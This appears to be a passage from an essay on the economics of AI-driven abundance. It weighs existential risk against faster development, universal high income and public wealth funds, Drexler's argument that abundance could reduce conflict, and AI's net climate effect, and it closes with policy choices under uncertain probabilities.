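In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that the bottlenecks, or "weak links", that delay AI's large economic gains may also bring its risks forward. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system, even without cheap steel or electricity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on the same work to argue that growth will speed up only modestly for some time, even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

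The case for spending on safety holds even if we assume abundance. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume that energy and hardware never limit growth. They still find that, with realistic risk aversion, society should pay a great deal to avoid extinction and should sometimes not build the AI at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a typical American, more than a year's output per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified even without counting future generations. A planner can support that spending whatever electricity costs in 2039. By contrast, skipping safety tests to reach abundance sooner is a poor bet if abundance is unlikely.

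### Longer lives and cheap expertise

The argument for speed is much stronger when it relies on health. If AI halved death rates but growth stayed at 2%, the version of Jones's model in which wellbeing levels off would justify a risk of up to 26%. Even a 10% fall in death rates would justify 5.2%, almost as much as a tenfold rise in consumption. Longer lives add whole years of wellbeing, while extra consumption can only raise each year's wellbeing from 6 towards 7.

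The acceptable risk still depends on how likely the improvement is. It is 15% with a 50% chance of halving death rates, and 1.7% with a 5% chance. If the improvement is certain but comes twenty years late, the acceptable risk is 19%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed case of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that 170,000 people die every day and asks what would be best for the people alive now, whose average remaining life expectancy he puts at 40 years. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years, so developing it would raise average life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone were above 97%. If it added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, and usually finds that the best delay is no more than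 a few years.

Bostrom's case hardly depends on abundance. He finds that the best launch date changes little if superintelligence makes life 1,000 or 10,000 times better than now rather than more modestly better. His case does depend on a cure for ageing and on how much people care about the distant future. If a successful launch had only a 5% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, average life expectancy would still be 108 years, and the cut-off would be 63%.

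A discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as medium, changes the result. With a constant death rate, the discounted value of a life in years is 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate:

- Without superintelligence: 1/(0.03 + 1/40) = 18.2
- With a cure for ageing: 1/(0.03 + 1/1,400) = 32.6

The cut-off is now 44% if the cure is certain and under 4% if the chance of the cure is 5%. Someone who doubts the cure and discounts the future should therefore be far more cautious than someone who uses the 97% figure.

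Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls arguing for acceleration in the present circumstances "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65. So even someone who considers only their own survival may prefer to go slowly if they think the danger is high and more time would reduce it.

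Some gains in health and knowledge may not require the riskiest systems. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, Khosla expects nearly free AI tutors for every child and nearly free medical expertise for everyone. These services need computing power, but not cheap metals or a breakthrough in fusion. More clinical trial sites and better ways for clinics to use existing AI would be useful with or without abundance. The argument for rushing to build superintelligence because only it could cure ageing depends on superintelligence actually delivering that cure.

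### Would plenty make redistribution easy?

In April 2026 Musk called on the US government to send people cheques large enough to provide a "universal high income", which he described as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he expects no inflation from the cheques, because output would outgrow the money supply. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, considers this possible but calls it "wishful thinking".

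The plan depends on abundance because the cheques would be so expensive. Paying $50,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $13.5 trillion, roughly 44% of an economy producing $31 trillion a year. If output were ten times larger, the same payments would take about 4% of it.

People could need the money long before output grows that much. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, output is 32% larger than it would otherwise be, and unemployment is nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Cheques of $50,000 would then cost about a third of output. The State of AI, a newsletter citing the technical report, adds that income from capital is 81% higher, while workers' total pay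 is almost the same as without AI. In the mildest scenario, output is only 1.6% larger and jobs are hardly affected. The extreme scenario is only one possibility, but it shows that a serious distribution problem could arise without anything close to radical abundance.

Abundance does not by itself make everyone financially secure. Jones notes that American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Most Americans live in great abundance by the standards of 1870, yet Khosla writes that 40% of Americans can't cover an unexpected expense of $400.

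Khosla's claim that abundance needs political permission is therefore better supported than the idea that abundance makes politics unnecessary. He told Fortune (2026) that AI will be able to do 80% of jobs from about 2030 and that prices will be very low by 2040. But he argues that capitalism exists "by permission of democracy", and that voters will have to choose how to share the gains. His essay proposes "transition funds", similar to Norway's oil fund, if growth rises from 2% to 5% a year. At 5%, output takes 47 years to grow tenfold, so the funds could start paying out decades before radical abundance.

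Several AI companies also treat distribution as a problem that policy must solve. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund financed partly by AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). In *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), Anthropic says that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, the central challenge will be sharing the gains widely rather than stimulating growth.

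Growiec and colleagues examine which policies would reduce inequality if AI automates some essential work, and which would if it automates all of it. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital, works in both cases, but people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Taxes on capital that pay for a basic income also work in both cases, but owners may move their capital abroad or lobby to keep the payments small. Fixed payments would matter less as the economy grew, so Growiec and colleagues suggest tying payments to income from capital.

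A tax on AI use, often called a token tax, could reduce inequality for a while, but in this model it stops doing so as AI's share of income shrinks. Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax on it, but natural resources of all kinds earn less than 5% of income, so a land tax could not pay for a universal high income any time soon.

In countries without leading AI companies, much of the income from AI may go to foreign owners whom the government can't easily tax. A national fund that owned shares in foreign companies would recover some of it.

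A planner can now set up a public fund and a reliable way of paying people, with payments that depend on what the fund earns. If AI produces less than expected, the payments will be small, but the government will not have promised money it doesn't have. Guaranteeing a high income before the output exists, or running down pensions because money will soon stop mattering, would be a bet that abundance will arrive by Musk's date.

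### Would rivals have less to fight over?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that the prospect of vastly greater resources could reduce conflict. In the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), he imagines two rivals who each control half of the world's resources. One can gain only at the other's expense if the total is fixed, but if it is about to grow a thousandfold, both can become far richer, and fighting over the shares puts that gain at risk. Drexler calls futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

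A small calculation shows how much growth this needs. Suppose each rival's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of its resources, and one rival considers seizing 90% of the total. If the attempt fails, the attacker keeps what it has today but gets none of the growth. The third column shows the minimum probability of failure that would make the attempt a bad idea.

| Growth in total resources | Gain in wellbeing from keeping half | Chance of failure that deters an attack |
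|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | Above 59% |
| Tenfold | 2.30 | Above 20% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | Above 8% |
| 5% chance of thousandfold, otherwise none | 0.35 | Above 63% |

The attacker gains an extra 0.59 in every row from having 90% of the resources instead of half. More resources make peace more attractive only because the attacker has more to lose. If the rivals think a thousandfold expansion has only a 5% chance of happening, it deters them slightly less than a guaranteed 50% increase would.

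The argument can hold before abundance arrives, but only if rivals expect it and trust each other to share it. Drexler also stresses that they must face something like a single decision about one very large expansion. If output grows over decades, they make a long series of smaller decisions, each closer to the first row of the table. Slow or late abundance would therefore do much less for peace, even if output eventually grew just as large.

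Drexler admits that some rivalries are not about resources. Wanting power over others is a problem at any level of wealth, and countries may fear a neighbour whose new factories could produce weapons. He thinks countries could defend themselves even if resources were very unequal, but says this needs more study. Competition for status and for particular pieces of land would also continue.

Khosla's essay is good evidence that expecting abundance doesn't make people less competitive. He foresees nearly free expertise and very cheap labour, yet he calls losing the AI race to China a far greater danger than AI itself and wants "wartime mobilization" for technological leadership. He thinks the winner will gain the power to shape other countries' political systems. This belief is also his main reason for opposing regulation that would slow AI, and it doesn't depend on goods becoming cheap. 80,000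 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* warns that disputes over who controls AI or receives its benefits could escalate into conflict.

Governments could still negotiate about sharing the gains, since an agreement tied to actual growth would cost little if growth is slow. Direct lines between governments and ways to check what the other side is building would also reduce the danger of war, whether or not abundance arrives. Khosla considers AI treaties pointless because nobody could verify them, but that is a reason to work on verification first. Weakening defences because rivals will soon be too rich to fight would mean relying both on abundance arriving and on rivals acting sensibly.

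### Will AI repay its energy use?

Many people expect AI to cut more greenhouse gas emissions than it causes, by running power grids better, saving fuel and finding cleaner materials. *Green and intelligent* (2025), by Nicholas Stern and colleagues, argues this. Moderate savings are enough if they only have to offset emissions from AI's own energy use. The argument is much harder to support if AI also makes the whole economy grow, because the savings would then have to offset emissions from that growth too.

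Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) include that growth in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They added AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, and compared two scenarios. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the other, it resembles an industrial revolution, and output per person is growing by 4.1% a year in 2100 instead of 1.8%. The table shows the results if climate policy stays weak.

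| | No added AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO₂ a year | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | | About a fifth | About a quarter |

Ye and colleagues assume that AI applications save 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035, midway between estimates from Stern's group and the IEA, and the savings grow later. But in their model, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes in 2100 in the milder case and 40.4 billion in the stronger one, and the larger economy adds another 12.8 billion and 21.2 billion, respectively. To cancel these increases, AI would have to reduce the carbon emitted per unit of economic activity by about 28% in the milder case and 90% in the stronger one.

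Some of the assumptions may make the result too pessimistic. The weak climate policy is a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 in 2100. The model also has no separate energy industry, so it can't capture what would happen if AI made solar power or fusion much cheaper. A 90% reduction would be plausible in a world that ran on very cheap clean electricity. But 4.1% growth is far slower than radical abundance within a decade would require, and faster growth with the same fuels would produce more emissions.

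The climate argument therefore depends on clean energy becoming abundant before everything else does. A delay would do lasting harm, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. If the world relied on a breakthrough that came twenty years late, and kept emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year until then, the delay would add about 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and roughly 0.4°C of warming.

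A higher carbon price is a good choice in both cases. With the best carbon price in the model, climate costs take less than 4% of AI's economic gains in the milder case and about 1% in the stronger one. The best price for 2100 is $291 a tonne in the milder case and $557 in the stronger one, so a government can start now and adjust the price as it learns how fast AI is changing the economy. Ye and colleagues also find that climate policy makes investing in AI more worthwhile, because it limits warming's damage to the economy that AI serves. Postponing emission cuts until AI finds a cheaper way to make them risks large losses if that takes too long.

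### What if the base rates are too low?

A believer in abundance could reply that this caution relies on probabilities from ordinary periods, in which rare transformations hardly appear. A forecaster in 1750 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years of economic growth would have given the Industrial Revolution almost no chance. Jones notes that American growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years, yet he considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed it up.

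The fact that AI is unprecedented is a good reason not to treat a base rate of 1% as the final answer. But it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 3% or 30%, and it applies to dangers as well as benefits. Jones argues that AI is most likely to threaten human survival in the same futures where it raises living standards most. Someone who raises the probability of abundance because AI is unprecedented should therefore raise the probability of disaster too, and in the speed argument these two adjustments at least partly cancel.

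Ignoring a small chance of abundance can also be harmful. If machines began to do most work within a few years, a country with no way to share the income could see wages collapse while its economy boomed. A country that took ten years to approve a power line would get little benefit from cheap energy. Once a small group owned most of the AI and robots, it could use its wealth to resist change.

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion preparing laws for a public fund and faster permits for power lines, and being unprepared for abundance would cost $500 billion. The preparation is worth paying for if the chance of abundance is above 0.2%. The government could also cancel a $20 billion grid upgrade, expecting new technology to make it unnecessary. If abundance comes, the government saves $20 billion, but if not, shortages leave it $60 billion worse off overall. Cancelling is worthwhile only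 if the chance of abundance is above 75%. A planner who puts the chance at 5% should prepare the laws and go ahead with the grid upgrade.

Policies can also change automatically as evidence arrives. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60% to about 45% by 2030. A law could increase payments from a public fund whenever the share drops below, say, 55%. Legislators could agree on this rule without first agreeing on whether Musk is right about 2036.
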